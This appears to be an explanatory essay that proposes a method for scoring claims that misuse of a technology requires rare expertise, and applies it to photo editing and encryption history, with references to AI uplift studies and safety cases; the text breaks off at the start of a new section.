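# How well have claims that misuse needs rare expertise held up over time?

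## What the claim says and how to check it

People who assess the dangers of a technology often argue that misuse will stay rare because few people have the skill it needs. This is an expertise claim. People have made or disputed such claims about photo editing, cryptography, gene editing, 3D-printed firearms, and computer-generated images and voices. In all five fields, enough years have passed to compare the claims with what happened. The comparison is useful because AI companies now reason in a similar way when they decide whether a new system is safe to release.

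Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a recent version of the claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that individuals pose a limited risk as long as only a small, highly trained group has the ability. He says this has been true so far, but fears that because of AI it will no longer be true.

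### Four premises

Laid out as an argument, an expertise claim has four premises:

1. The harm requires a particular skill, S.
2. Few people have S.
3. The few who have S seldom want to do the harm.
4. S will stay scarce for the whole period in question.

If all four premises are true, the harm stays rare for that period. If one is false, the harm may still stay rare, but because of luck or some other obstacle. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

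Good evidence that the harm requires S would be people without S trying, with decent tools and plenty of time, and failing. Expert testimony is weaker evidence, because experts know the route they took themselves, through a degree and years of practice, and may never have looked for a shorter one. It also matters how long S takes to learn. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) mentions amateur biologists in Manchester who struggled with a micropipette, a hand tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The more practised members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn, so the barrier was real but took only weeks to overcome.

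Checking whether few people have the required skill mostly means counting graduates, licence holders and people who work in the trade. Even a rare skill can be held by many people. If one person in 100,000 has it, about 80,000 people in the world do.

The premise about motive needs evidence about what skilled people do. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. He also names exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a biodefence researcher. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough skill to release sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes him as saying that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated".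 Being well educated falls well short of having S, so the remark weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. The named cases show that the correlation is imperfect, but they don't give a rate, because nobody has compared them with the number of skilled people who did nothing.

A simple calculation shows how much that correlation matters. Let N be the number of people with access to a technology, s the share of them who have the skill, and k the share of skilled people who want to do the harm. The number both able and willing is N × s × k. If a tool gives everyone the skill, the number becomes N × m, where m is the share of the whole population that wants to do the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 has the skill and that the wish to do harm is a tenth as common among skilled people as in the whole population. The tool multiplies the number of able and willing people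 by 100,000. A factor of 10,000 comes from spreading the skill, and another factor of 10 comes from spreading it to people with worse intentions, a factor that would be larger if fewer of the experts wanted to do harm.

The claim that the required expertise will stay scarce is a forecast. Present facts support it only weakly, and it has to be tested against what happens in later years. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a study for the US Department of Defense, describes its ranking of risks as a snapshot in time. Its committee expected some barriers to fall but thought it impossible to predict precisely when.

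### Skill among the other barriers

A skill barrier is the training or experience a person must have before they can do something. People who have the skill to do harm may still lack the materials or money, be deterred by the law, or not want to do it. Some projects also need an organisation, because no single person can do all the work. A banknote forger who draws well but cannot get the right paper faces a materials barrier, so the rarity of his banknotes is not evidence of how many people can draw.

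These barriers are easy to confuse because they all lead to the same observation, that little misuse happens. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk in the journal *Health Security*, treats a harmful event as a chain of steps, at each of which an actor may fail. Where the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most. If the hardest step is obtaining a controlled material, a tool that removes the skill barrier will hardly change the number of attacks, and an observer who counts only attacks will wrongly conclude that the skill barrier held. The record therefore needs separate entries for what non-specialists *can* do and what they *have done*. The model also shows that as the number of necessary steps falls, weak but numerous actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source of an event.

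Someone who pays a specialist does not need the specialist's training, so a service for hire lowers the skill barrier just as a simple machine does. But hiring still leaves organisational barriers. *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, a 2011 article by Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, reports a counter-argument from the researchers Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. They argue that even if terrorists recruited a first-rate team of scientists, its members would still have to get along and make the technology work in a new place.

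### Tacit knowledge and de-skilling

How long a skill stays scarce depends partly on the kind of knowledge it requires. Tucker separates explicit knowledge, which someone can write down as a recipe and send to a stranger, from tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from one another and find hard to put into words. Jefferson and colleagues quote Michael Polanyi, a chemist who wrote about scientific practice: "we can know more than we can tell". Explicit knowledge spreads as fast as a publication does, while tacit knowledge usually takes an apprenticeship or a long stretch of trial and error to acquire, and it fades when people stop practising.

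Jefferson and colleagues use the sociologist Harry Collins's classification to distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down but never has been, perhaps because people were unwilling or it was impractical. Bodily knowledge can be learned only by doing. The third kind belongs to a team whose members each know different things, and it makes sense to score it as an organisational barrier. The weak kind seems the easiest for AI to supply, while bodily skills presumably still take practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and Amodei compares what he fears with technical support, where a patient helper talks a customer through a fault the customer does not understand.

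De-skilling is a fall over time in the skill a task requires, because tools, kits, services or instructions take over part of the work. Tucker describes two schools of thought about it in biology. One expects automation and commercial kits to open advanced techniques to people with basic training. The other emphasizes the tacit knowledge that techniques require even with kits. Tucker read the evidence as showing that de-skilling is uneven. By 2011, advanced high-school students could use a few standard genetic-engineering techniques, while other techniques remained confined to specialists.

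Participants at a 2014 workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues offered an analogy for the sceptical side. Manufacturers build aeroplanes systematically from well-understood parts, yet no ordinary member of the public can build one and run an airline with it. This is a good reason not to read "standardised" as "easy". But a person who wants to get to Madrid only needs to buy a ticket, so whether a field has lost its skill barrier depends on which result people want.

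Forecasts that a technology would soon need less skill (de-skilling) have also failed. Tucker cites the historian Helen Anne Curry's work on plant breeding between 1925 and 1955, when agricultural interests promised that radium, x-rays and chemicals would soon let amateur gardeners create new varieties. Breeders did produce new roses and orchids with these methods, but amateurs never took them up as promised. A fair check has to assess warnings that expertise will stop being a barrier as well as claims that it will remain one.

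### Uplift and risk cases

In the AI debate, uplift usually means how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet, but definitions vary. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which involves no human.

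*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. A value of 1.0 means no uplift. If 10% of novices finish a task unaided and 30% finish it with the system, uplift is 3.0. The ratio is easy to read and lets researchers compare unlike tasks, but it doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also 3.0, and if nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is undefined, which is a problem because the hardest tasks are the ones that worry people most. The comparison group matters just as much, since "people alone" may now mean people with a search engine or last year's AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, as well as whether people finished.

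A risk case, which most of the literature calls a safety case, is a developer's documented argument that the risk from an AI system is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the argument is valid. One possible argument, called the inability argument, is that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm. Developers can base it on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they say they will add safeguards. The inability argument can contain an unstated expertise claim, since "not capable enough" may mean that a novice who has the system would still lack the skill.

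Buhl and colleagues' sample case has a time limit. It allows for one year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once improvements reach that amount, the developer must write a new case. An expertise claim also needs a time limit, because the scarcity it describes may not last.

### Putting the claim in checkable form

Many old predictions were phrased too loosely to score, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it comes true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

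An expertise claim becomes checkable once it names four things:

- **Who** cannot do it. The usual answer is a non-specialist, or novice: someone without training or work experience in the field concerned.
- **What result** they cannot get.
- **What quality** the result must reach, and who or what judges it.
- **Until when** this will stay true.

Quality tends to cause the most trouble. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand to London". Some people would count a press release as expansion, others a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these arrive months apart. Decision analysts test such wording by imagining a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper but has no judgement of her own. If she would have to ask what the question means before answering, the wording needs more work. Rethink Priorities'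 *Types of specification problems in forecasting* also recommends naming an authoritative source in advance, thinking through the borderline cases, and saying what happens if the source stops publishing.

A checker who rewrites a claim may make it easier or harder to satisfy than its author meant. The checker should therefore keep the original wording next to the new version and, where two readings are fair, score both. It also helps to note how confident the author was, because a failed claim made at 90% confidence is a bigger error than one made at 55%. Muehlhauser found that forecasters rarely stated their confidence.

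Claims also change when challenged. By Amodei's account, sceptics said in 2023 that language models added nothing to what Google already offered, and later said that the models could not give end-to-end help with a biological weapon. He treats this as a retreat, but the two claims are about different results, so each needs to be scored separately, with its own dates.

### Five dates and a verdict

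Once the claim is in this form, the checker looks for five dates.

- **The claim.** When did someone first publish it in a form that a reader could check?
- **The first demonstration by experts.** When did specialists show in public that the result was possible?
- **The first easy tool.** When did the first product, file, default setting or service appear that let a non-specialist get the result at the named quality?
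- **The first documented misuse by a non-specialist.** A court record or an official investigation is the best source.
- **Routine misuse.** When did misuse become frequent enough to appear in official counts or large surveys, beyond single cases?

The time from the demonstration to the easy tool is how long only experts could produce the result, and the time from the claim to the easy tool is how long the claim held true. Sometimes the easy tool came before the claim, which means the claim was wrong from the start.

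The time between an easy-to-use tool becoming available and its first misuse measures how quickly people with a motive act on an ability they already have. A period without misuse therefore doesn't prove that misuse still requires rare skill. Amodei, though very worried about biological attacks, says he would bet against them happening the instant they become widely possible. The date of first misuse is also biased late, because it is the date of the first case that somebody noticed and recorded.

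Four verdicts are then available:

- **Held.** The named period ended, and non-specialists still could not get the result at the named quality.
- **Fell.** An easy tool put the result within their reach before the period ended. Where the author named no period, the verdict is the same and the lifetime goes beside it.
- **Held for one use but not another.** The claim covered several results or qualities, and they came apart.
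- **Still standing.** The barrier had not fallen by December 2026, and the period is still running or the author never named one. Only a minimum lifetime is known.

All four verdicts are about the skill barrier. Misuse can stay rare after that barrier falls, because hard-to-get materials, the law or lack of interest can still prevent it. The two misuse dates are included to identify such cases.

### An invented example

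In an invented example, a bank's head of security tells a newspaper in 1990, "Forging a signature takes a trained penman, so we will never see much of it." A checker rewrites this as "Until the end of 2010, nobody without training in penmanship will be able to forge a customer's signature on a cheque well enough for a bank clerk to accept it on sight." The checker added the end date because "never" sets no date for checking the claim, and must say so in a note beside it.

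The checker then looks for dates. In 1984 a professional penman fooled clerks in a public test. In 1998 a shop chain started selling a cheap copying device that could do the same. In 2001 a court convicted an untrained shop assistant who had used one, and in 2006 the national fraud statistics began listing forged cheques of this kind separately. Only experts could fool clerks this way for 14 years, from 1984 to 1998, and the claim survived for 8 years. The first known misuse came 3 years after the device went on sale, and misuse became routine 5 years after that. The verdict is that the claim failed 12 years before its end date.

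All of this rests on the phrase "well enough for a bank clerk". With the claim and the end date left alone and only the quality changed, the record looks like this:

| Quality the forgery must reach | First easy tool | First documented misuse by a non-specialist | Routine misuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces someone who has never seen the real signature | Any pen, long before 1990 | Before 1990 | Before 1990 | Fell, with a lifetime of zero |
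| Convinces a bank clerk at a glance | 1998 | 2001 | 2006 | Fell after 8 years |
| Convinces a forensic examiner who has samples to compare | None by the end of 2010 | None known | None | Held |

The same newspaper sentence was wrong from the start, right for eight years, or right throughout, depending on how it is read. If the security chief meant both clerks and examiners, the claim held for one use but not the other. If the checker keeps the word "never" and no tool has fooled the examiner, the examiner's version still holds, with a lifetime of at least 36 years as of 2026. Each verdict is legitimate because banks lose money when clerks are fooled, while courts make mistakes when examiners are. The right quality to use in the check is the one at which the harm in question occurs.

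### Common errors

One mistake is to score a vague claim as if it were precise. Tucker quotes a 2007 report whose four co-authors wrote that in ten years "it may be easier" to synthesise almost any disease-causing virus than to obtain it in other ways. This forecast gives a date, which most such claims don't. But "may" is consistent with every outcome, and "easier" doesn't specify for whom. Tucker points out that the co-authors did not mean that people with only basic training would be among the first to manage it. Anyone who marks the forecast right or wrong is therefore scoring their own interpretation of it. It is more accurate to record it as "not scorable as written" and then score each fair rewording.

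Another mistake is to count a stunt as routine misuse. After scientists had rebuilt the polio virus from its published sequence, a *Guardian* journalist ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA online, had it sent to a home address, and presented this as a sign of how easily terrorists could get the ingredients of a biological weapon. Jefferson and colleagues answer that buying a fragment is only the first step of a complicated process, and that the polio work had relied on the expertise and equipment of an academic laboratory. The journalist found a real gap in the screening of orders, but under the five dates his purchase counts as neither an easy tool nor a misuse, and the polio work counts as a demonstration by experts. Jefferson and colleagues also quote a 2013 essay in *Foreign Affairs* which said that all the key barriers had fallen "at least on a proof-of-principle basis". With that qualifier,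 the claim covers only what the best laboratories have done once, not what anyone can do. Studying only famous cases causes a related error, which becomes visible when one compares whole fields.

The opposite mistake is to treat "no known case" as "impossible". Most of the Swiss life scientists who took part in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. Participants noted that the tools had been around for years and that only one large-scale incident, the anthrax letters of 2001, had come out of research. That observation is reasonable, but the one incident seems to have been the work of an expert, so it counts against the premise about motive, and the absence of others doesn't show which barrier prevented them.

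By a standard rule in medicine, if an event never occurs among n people, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A trial in which 60 novices all fail at a task is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 5%, which offers little reassurance if a million people have the same tools. *Missing data as data* makes the related point that a count of zero burglaries means something different in a city where 99% of residents report no burglary than in one where only 10% have answered.

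For recorded misuse, this calculation usually can't be done because nobody knows n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find no recorded harm to ask how thorough the search for harm was, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance that warns drug companies against using voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is. News stories and court cases about misuse are much the same kind of voluntary report. An entry that reads "no known case by December 2026" should therefore include who was looking, where, and whether a failed attempt would have left any trace.

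## Photo editing: from million-dollar machines to every phone

In February 1982, *National Geographic* ran a cover photograph in which its staff had electronically moved one of the pyramids of Giza to fit the picture on an upright page. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Digital Imaging* calls it perhaps the most notorious example of such editing. The magazine used a system made by Scitex, which sold page-layout computers to publishers. *Digital Retouching* (Brand, Kelly and Kinney, 1985) describes how these machines worked. A laser scanner turned the photograph into data, and an operator then moved a pair of cursors across the screen. The machine copied the colour beneath one cursor to the spot beneath the other, so the operator could remove a hiker by painting sky or mountain over them, point by point.

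In *Photographs that lie*, Lasica (1989) put the price of a photo-editing system at $300,000 to $2 million. Publishers bought these systems mainly to cut production costs. Kelly (2008), in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*, recalls that customers also had to pay a trained operator. Editing therefore took both money and skill, but a customer with enough money could hire someone with the skill. Brand and colleagues estimated that a faked black-and-white photograph with a matching negative might cost a few thousand dollars.

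### How the price and the skill fell

Prices were already falling when Lasica wrote. About half a dozen photo-editing programs were on sale, and he warned that anyone with an $8,000 personal computer would soon be able to do what a Scitex could.

Photoshop began in 1987 as a graduate student's distraction from his thesis. According to Shustek (2013), in *Adobe Photoshop Source Code*, a scanner manufacturer gave out about 200 copies of an early version before Adobe shipped version 1.0 in early 1990. It ran only on the Macintosh and cost $895, according to Cult of Mac's *Photoshop*. In Pearson's *Charting New Directions* (2002), Adobe's co-founder John Warnock says he had compared this "little toy program" with the big Scitex machines and expected to sell at most 250 copies a month. Over the next ten years, people bought more than 3 million copies. That is about 25,000 a month, a hundred times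 his highest estimate, so even the head of the company selling Photoshop badly underestimated demand.

Pearson also quotes the photographer Jeff Schewe on how costs fell. In the 1980s, high-end retouching cost $1,200 an hour, or $20,000 to $30,000 for a project. Schewe bought an entire Macintosh system for $24,000 and paid for it with one job.

That was still a professional's purchase. Home users joined in from 1996, when Adobe launched PhotoDeluxe, a simpler program that often came free with a scanner or a new computer. In February 1998, *Seeing is no longer believing* (Zisman, 1998) described Vancouver high-school pupils pasting themselves into historical photographs, including one of Gandhi's Salt March, with ageing computers, a $200 scanner and a $140 camera. The pupils learned this quickly, though they had more trouble with lighting and shadows. The same month, the professional photographer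 Henshall wrote in *Beware False Reality* that even someone with modest experience could deceive viewers using "quickly acquired skills".

Witkowski (2002), in *Can Juries Really Believe What They See?*, went further, writing that people with no training could easily manipulate digital images, often in the same program they used to view them. She also noted that film users generally took their negatives to a professional developer, whereas owners of digital cameras processed their own pictures, so there was no longer a second person who might notice something wrong.

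Good figures for phones are harder to find. Amped Software's *Digital images trust must be earned* (2018) claims that altering a photo and circulating it had become "infinitely easier" in five years, partly because of smartphones, but the company sells forensic software and offers no numbers. Photoshop now runs on phones. By 2025, people could also upload a picture to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini and describe the change they wanted in a sentence. The software would then work out the shadows, which had troubled the Vancouver pupils.

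### Few people said it would stay hard

Hardly anybody in this field claimed that faking photographs took rare expertise, so there are few such claims to test. Warnings far outnumber reassurances, and most of the reassurances are about honesty. In 1985, *Time*'s chief of operations assured Brand and colleagues that the magazine did not doctor photographs. Four years later, a graphics editor at the *Los Angeles Times* told Lasica, "You've got to rely on people's ethics." Neither man suggested that faking a picture was too difficult. Photo editing is therefore good evidence of how fast a skill barrier can fall, but it doesn't show much about how often people are wrong to rely on one.

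*Intention and Artifice* (Mitchell, 1994), a chapter of a book about digital photography, comes closest to claiming that misuse needs expertise. Mitchell accepted that anybody with a personal computer and inexpensive software could fake a blurry picture of a fighter jet in a few minutes, but he argued that sharp, detailed photographs were harder to fake. A forger who changes an object's outline must also change its shading, shadow and any reflections so that they all agree. If a picture contains n kinds of visual evidence, an examiner has roughly n² relationships to cross-check. Mitchell thought that the difficulty of making a convincing alteration grew exponentially with the number of kinds of evidence, and that a forger was "likely to be caught by some subtle, overlooked inconsistency".

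This is a good argument about hand-altered pictures. But it depends on the forger having to find and fix every inconsistency personally, and software can take over that work. It also depends on the examiner already being suspicious. Mitchell himself says viewers who don't expect a fake will overlook quite blatant errors.

Two Florida lawyers, Barakat and Miller (2004), made a looser version of the claim in *Authentication of Digital Photographs Under the "Pictorial Testimony" Theory*. They wrote that an altered picture would look very convincing if the person altering it was "talented enough", and that forging a typed document took much less effort. Strictly, they claimed only that talent was sufficient, though they hinted that it was necessary. Their example was a 1994 *New York Newsday* cover on which the paper's artists showed the figure skaters Nancy Kerrigan and Tonya Harding on the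 ice together, days before they actually skated together. By 2004, however, school pupils had been making composites for at least six years.

Witkowski thought the public still couldn't make one kind of fake, the forged film negative. Citing a 1998 House of Lords report, she wrote that an operator could scan a film photograph, alter it and print a new negative that would fool even experts, but that the technology was expensive and unavailable to the general public. She describes a barrier of money and equipment more than of skill.

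### Whether examiners could catch the fakes

A more common reassurance was that specialists could still expose fakes, even if amateurs could make them. Nagosky (2005), in *The Admissibility of Digital Photographs in Criminal Cases*, told readers of an FBI bulletin that in the "rare cases" where a dishonest person falsified an image, the judicial system would recognise the problem and deal with it. Earlier that year, ASIS's *What's the Verdict on Digital Evidence?* (2005) had questioned whether even an expert could tell. *Digital Imaging Technology Issues for the Courts* (2011), by the US forensic working group SWGIT, said that trained people could detect manipulation "in most cases", but gave no detection rate.

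Hany Farid, a computer scientist who built detection tools, was more cautious. Enlarging or rotating part of a picture leaves statistical patterns among its pixels, and his software looked for them. In 2005 he told The Christian Science Monitor (*Seeing is no longer believing*) that his group had six such methods, and that they failed if the forger made a kind of change they didn't look for or compressed the file heavily. "We simply make it harder," he said. Three years later, in Scientific American's *Digital Forensics*, he wrote that anyone with a computer could easily make fakes that were very hard to detect, although beating some of the new tests would be well beyond the average user.

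The best evidence offered for examiners' skill is weaker than it looks. Vorder Bruegge (2008), in *Blind Verification of Image and Video Authentication Examinations*, described FBI verdicts that later events confirmed. Examiners judged a beheading video real, and investigators then found the body. They called a supposed murder film a forgery, and its maker admitted it. They judged child abuse images real, and police later identified the children. But the list can only include cases where the truth came out, and it gives no count of errors. Most of these verdicts also found real material to be real, which does little to test whether examiners can catch a good fake.

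### Dates and verdict

The famous cases of misuse don't help much in working out when non-specialists began misusing photo editing, because many of the culprits were professionals. The *Los Angeles Times* fired the photographer Brian Walski in 2003 for merging two pictures from Iraq, and in 2006 Reuters released a picture of Beirut to which the photographer Adnan Hajj had evidently added copied smoke.

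Few scientists are trained retouchers, so doctored images in research are better evidence of what non-experts can do. In 2005, Woo Suk Hwang's team in Seoul reported 11 stem cell colonies. According to *Scientific American*, an independent inquiry found that nine were fakes, based on doctored images of the other two. In the same article, Mike Rossner, a former managing editor of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, estimates that as many as a fifth of the manuscripts the journal accepted had a figure that had to be remade because of inappropriate manipulation. Some of that was presumably careless tidying, so his estimate overstates deliberate fraud. Still, it is a share of a known total, which is rare in the record of misuse.

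| | Fools someone who isn't expecting a fake | Survives a trained examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that this takes special skill | 2004, by implication | 1994 |
| First demonstration by experts | 1982 | Reported as possible by 1998 |
| First easy tool | 1996 to 1998 | Disputed |
| First documented misuse by a non-specialist | 2005 at the latest | Unknown |
| Routine misuse | By 2008, in one scientific journal | Unknown |
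| Verdict | Fell, with a lifetime of zero | Not scorable as written |

Only experts had the ability for 14 to 16 years. The first documented misuse came seven to nine years after the easy tool, but the actual gap was almost certainly shorter, since a private individual's fake seldom leads to an official inquiry.

Deception didn't always require editing, either. Mitchell recounts that after the Chernobyl disaster, somebody passed off a video of an Italian cement factory to two American television networks as footage of the damaged reactor. People now call this kind of deception a "cheap fake".

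### The forecast that photographs would stop being evidence

Those who expected photo editing to require less skill were right, but many also concluded that photographs could lose their value as evidence. Brand and colleagues opened their 1985 discussion with an imaginary lawyer telling a judge that photography had no place in any courtroom, because any picture could be a fake. In Lasica's article, George Wedding, director of photography at *The Sacramento Bee*, warned that the photograph "as a record of fact, may no longer exist in three or four years".

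Wedding's "may" makes the forecast imprecise, and he may have been thinking of newspapers more than courts. As a forecast about courts, it failed. His deadline passed in 1993 at the latest, and in 2001 the Supreme Court of Georgia said in *Almond v. State* that it knew of no authority for admitting digital photographs by a different procedure. By February 2004, courts had consistently allowed digital photographs and enhancement techniques, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weakness in Digital Evidence Targeted*.

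American courts had long relied on witnesses to vouch for photographs, whereas the forecasters had assumed that photographs counted as evidence because they were hard to fake. Barakat and Miller describe the usual procedure, in which a lawyer offers a relevant picture and asks a witness whether it fairly and accurately shows its subject. If the witness says yes, the judge admits it, and the other side may then cross-examine the witness and challenge the picture. The witness need not have taken the photograph or even know who did. Gerald Richards, a former head of the FBI's photographic unit, told *The Christian Science Monitor* that nobody had ever been able to prove a photograph genuine, and that a photograph is reliable because the photographer swears to it.

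Surveillance pictures are an exception, because there may be no witness to what they show. Courts then also ask when the camera recorded the picture, whether there is any sign of editing, whether the equipment worked, how its operators handled it, and who can identify the people shown.

Photographs stayed admissible in court, but they would have done so even if fakes had gone undetected. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that deliberate tampering was rare, but also that lawyers had brought few challenges. Edwin Imwinkelried, an expert on evidence law, told the paper that courts had examined most of those challenges "in a fairly superficial way".

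### Why institutions moved slowly

Courts had little reason to rewrite the witness rule because it worked for any kind of picture, but police forces had to change more. Lord Craig of Radley, opening a House of Lords (1998) debate on digital evidence, said that a fake might be undetectable without an audit trail, a record of everything done to an image. The Police Scientific Development Branch's *Digital Imaging Procedure* (2002) advised British police to keep written audit trails, as they did for film. American trainers estimated in 2004 that only 25% to 30% of police departments had switched to digital photography. The police in Santa Clara, California, had bought 30 digital cameras but were waiting to use them until they had rules for securing the original images.

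Newspapers tended to write rules about photo editing after an embarrassment. The *Asbury Park Press* in New Jersey banned electronic tampering with news photos after one of its editors removed a man from one. Brand bet in 1985 that public pressure would make *National Geographic* renounce such editing within a year. By 1989, its associate art director had promised Lasica that the magazine would never again move a wonder of the world in a photo. Yet in 1998 the *Vancouver Sun*, which called itself the world's first all-digital newspaper, still had no written policy, according to Zisman. Such rules also applied only to a newspaper's staff, not to the millions of other people who now had the software.

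Lawyers were still arguing about basic questions 15 years after the Lords report, when Zoltie (2013) asked whether sharpening a photograph of a scar was acceptable in an injury claim. More recently, *Petition PE2185* to the Scottish Parliament has called for a law under which criminal courts would admit a digital photo or screenshot only if someone could independently authenticate it, unless both sides agreed otherwise.

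## Cryptography: from specialist software to a default setting

Encryption scrambles a file or message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most encryption is legitimate and protects people. Banks encrypt payments, companies encrypt trade secrets, and police encrypt their radios so that suspects can't listen in. But drug dealers can also encrypt their accounts and calls, which can make search warrants and court-ordered wiretaps useless. In the 1990s, American police and the FBI treated encryption by criminals as a misuse of the technology, and the Clinton administration wanted controls on the technology.

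Criminals rarely used encryption in 1996, when a National Academies committee wrote in *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information* that digitally encrypted phone calls had so far caused police no significant trouble. The committee explained that criminals tend to use whatever the general public uses, and the public encrypted very little. It also pointed out that one person can encrypt a file alone, but both people in a conversation must know how to encrypt it.

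### Denning and Baugh's survey

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was a leading academic supporter of controls on encryption. The administration also argued for controls but, according to Garfinkel's *Encryption expert revises views* (1997), would not list specific investigations that encryption had obstructed. Denning and William Baugh, a vice president of a defence contractor, looked for examples.

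In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) describe how they collected more than 20 incidents. From late February 1997 they emailed a questionnaire to two mailing lists, one for investigators of high-tech crime and one for people in intelligence, and to many individual police and forensic specialists. Some recipients passed it on. Denning and Baugh also asked the FBI, questioned investigators at an FBI conference in March, and talked informally to people they knew.

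A survey like this can provide examples but not a rate, because investigators with a good encryption story are more likely to reply. Denning and Baugh got a rate from the FBI's computer forensics team, which counted the encryption cases at headquarters and estimated the number in field offices. The team concluded that it had encountered encryption in 5–6% of 2,000 cases in 1996, or a little over 100. Denning and Baugh applied the 5% figure to estimates of all computer forensics cases and got 250–500 encryption cases in the United States and 500–1,000 worldwide. The worldwide figure implies that they assumed 10,000 to 20,000 forensics cases.

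They also estimated that the number was growing by 50–100% a year. At those rates, 500–1,000 cases would become anywhere from 29,000 to a million in ten years, so the estimate is of little use for predicting the long run.

The FBI began collecting proper data in April 1998. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) gives the count up to 9 December, when 12 of 299 reports, or 4%, mentioned encryption. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, so the apparent fall from 5–6% could be chance. Denning and Baugh suggested that the share might also have fallen because, as computers became easier to use, more criminals who lacked the skill to encrypt anything were using them. The number of encryption cases could then grow while their share stayed flat.

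Encryption also stopped fewer investigations than Denning had expected. Usually the suspect handed over the key, or investigators found it on a disk, guessed the password or relied on other evidence. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with the skill to make sarin, encrypted its records but left the key on a floppy disk. Eric Thompson, whose company recovered data for the police, reported success with 80–85% of mass-market commercial software. In 90% of cases the weak point was outside the encryption. There were exceptions, and even successful code-breaking could delay a case by months or years. Still, Denning stopped advocating controls and told Garfinkel that she was "in a greater state of questioning about what we should do". Her findings are more credible because they went against her earlier position.

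### Why organised crime mostly did without it

Most of the investigators Denning and Baugh talked to had not seen large criminal groups use encryption much. Denning and Baugh attributed this partly to "the difficulty and overhead of using encryption", especially the staff time it took. They also thought these groups already felt fairly safe from the police. Skill was therefore only one of the barriers. According to the 1999 article, a device for encrypting phone calls also cost several hundred dollars, and the person at the other end needed a compatible one.

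Criminals also had substitutes for encryption. A Dallas detective who had worked on drug cases for ten years had come across encryption only once, in a ring selling ecstasy, whose dealers he thought were younger and better educated than most. The big dealers he knew of kept changing phones instead of encrypting their calls.

The criminals who did encrypt were mostly people who already knew computers well, such as hackers. Dutch gangs hired hackers to do it for them. The Italian mafia reportedly encrypted without outside help by downloading Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. US export rules restricted the program but not printed copies of its code, so volunteers scanned a printout of version 5.0 and put the program on a server in Norway. By 1997, then, neither price nor law kept many people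 from strong encryption. Those who still didn't use it probably found it too difficult or saw no need for it.

### Could ordinary people use PGP?

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested how difficult PGP 5.0 was to use. The program was marketed as making cryptography "accessible for novice computer users". They recruited 12 people who used email regularly but couldn't explain the kind of encryption PGP relies on. All had been to college, and some were programmers.

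Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign who had to email five colleagues a secret itinerary, encrypted and digitally signed. In PGP, every user has two keys. Anyone can use a person's public key to encrypt a message to them, but only that person's private key can decrypt it. The participants therefore had to create a key pair, publish the public key, fetch their colleagues' public keys, and then sign, encrypt and send the message. They had 90 minutes, the manuals, and some help by email from a tester who posed as the colleagues.

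Only a third of the 12 managed it. Seven at first encrypted the message with their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't have read it. Another created a pair of keys for each colleague. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of these seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically.

With only 12 participants, the true success rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Someone with a strong motive could also spend longer than ninety minutes. In their 1999 article, Denning and Baugh describe a California suspect who bought another computer before his arrest. Within ten days he began trying encryption programs, eventually settling on PGP, and the police were never able to read his files. He may have been good with computers already, but his case suggests that a determined person could learn PGP without years of training.

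Few people are that determined, however. Whitten and Tygar note that people use computers to send email or browse the web, and easily put off learning about security or assume that it is working. Even a small difficulty is enough to keep people from using encryption if they never set out to use it.

### Two forecasts about what would change

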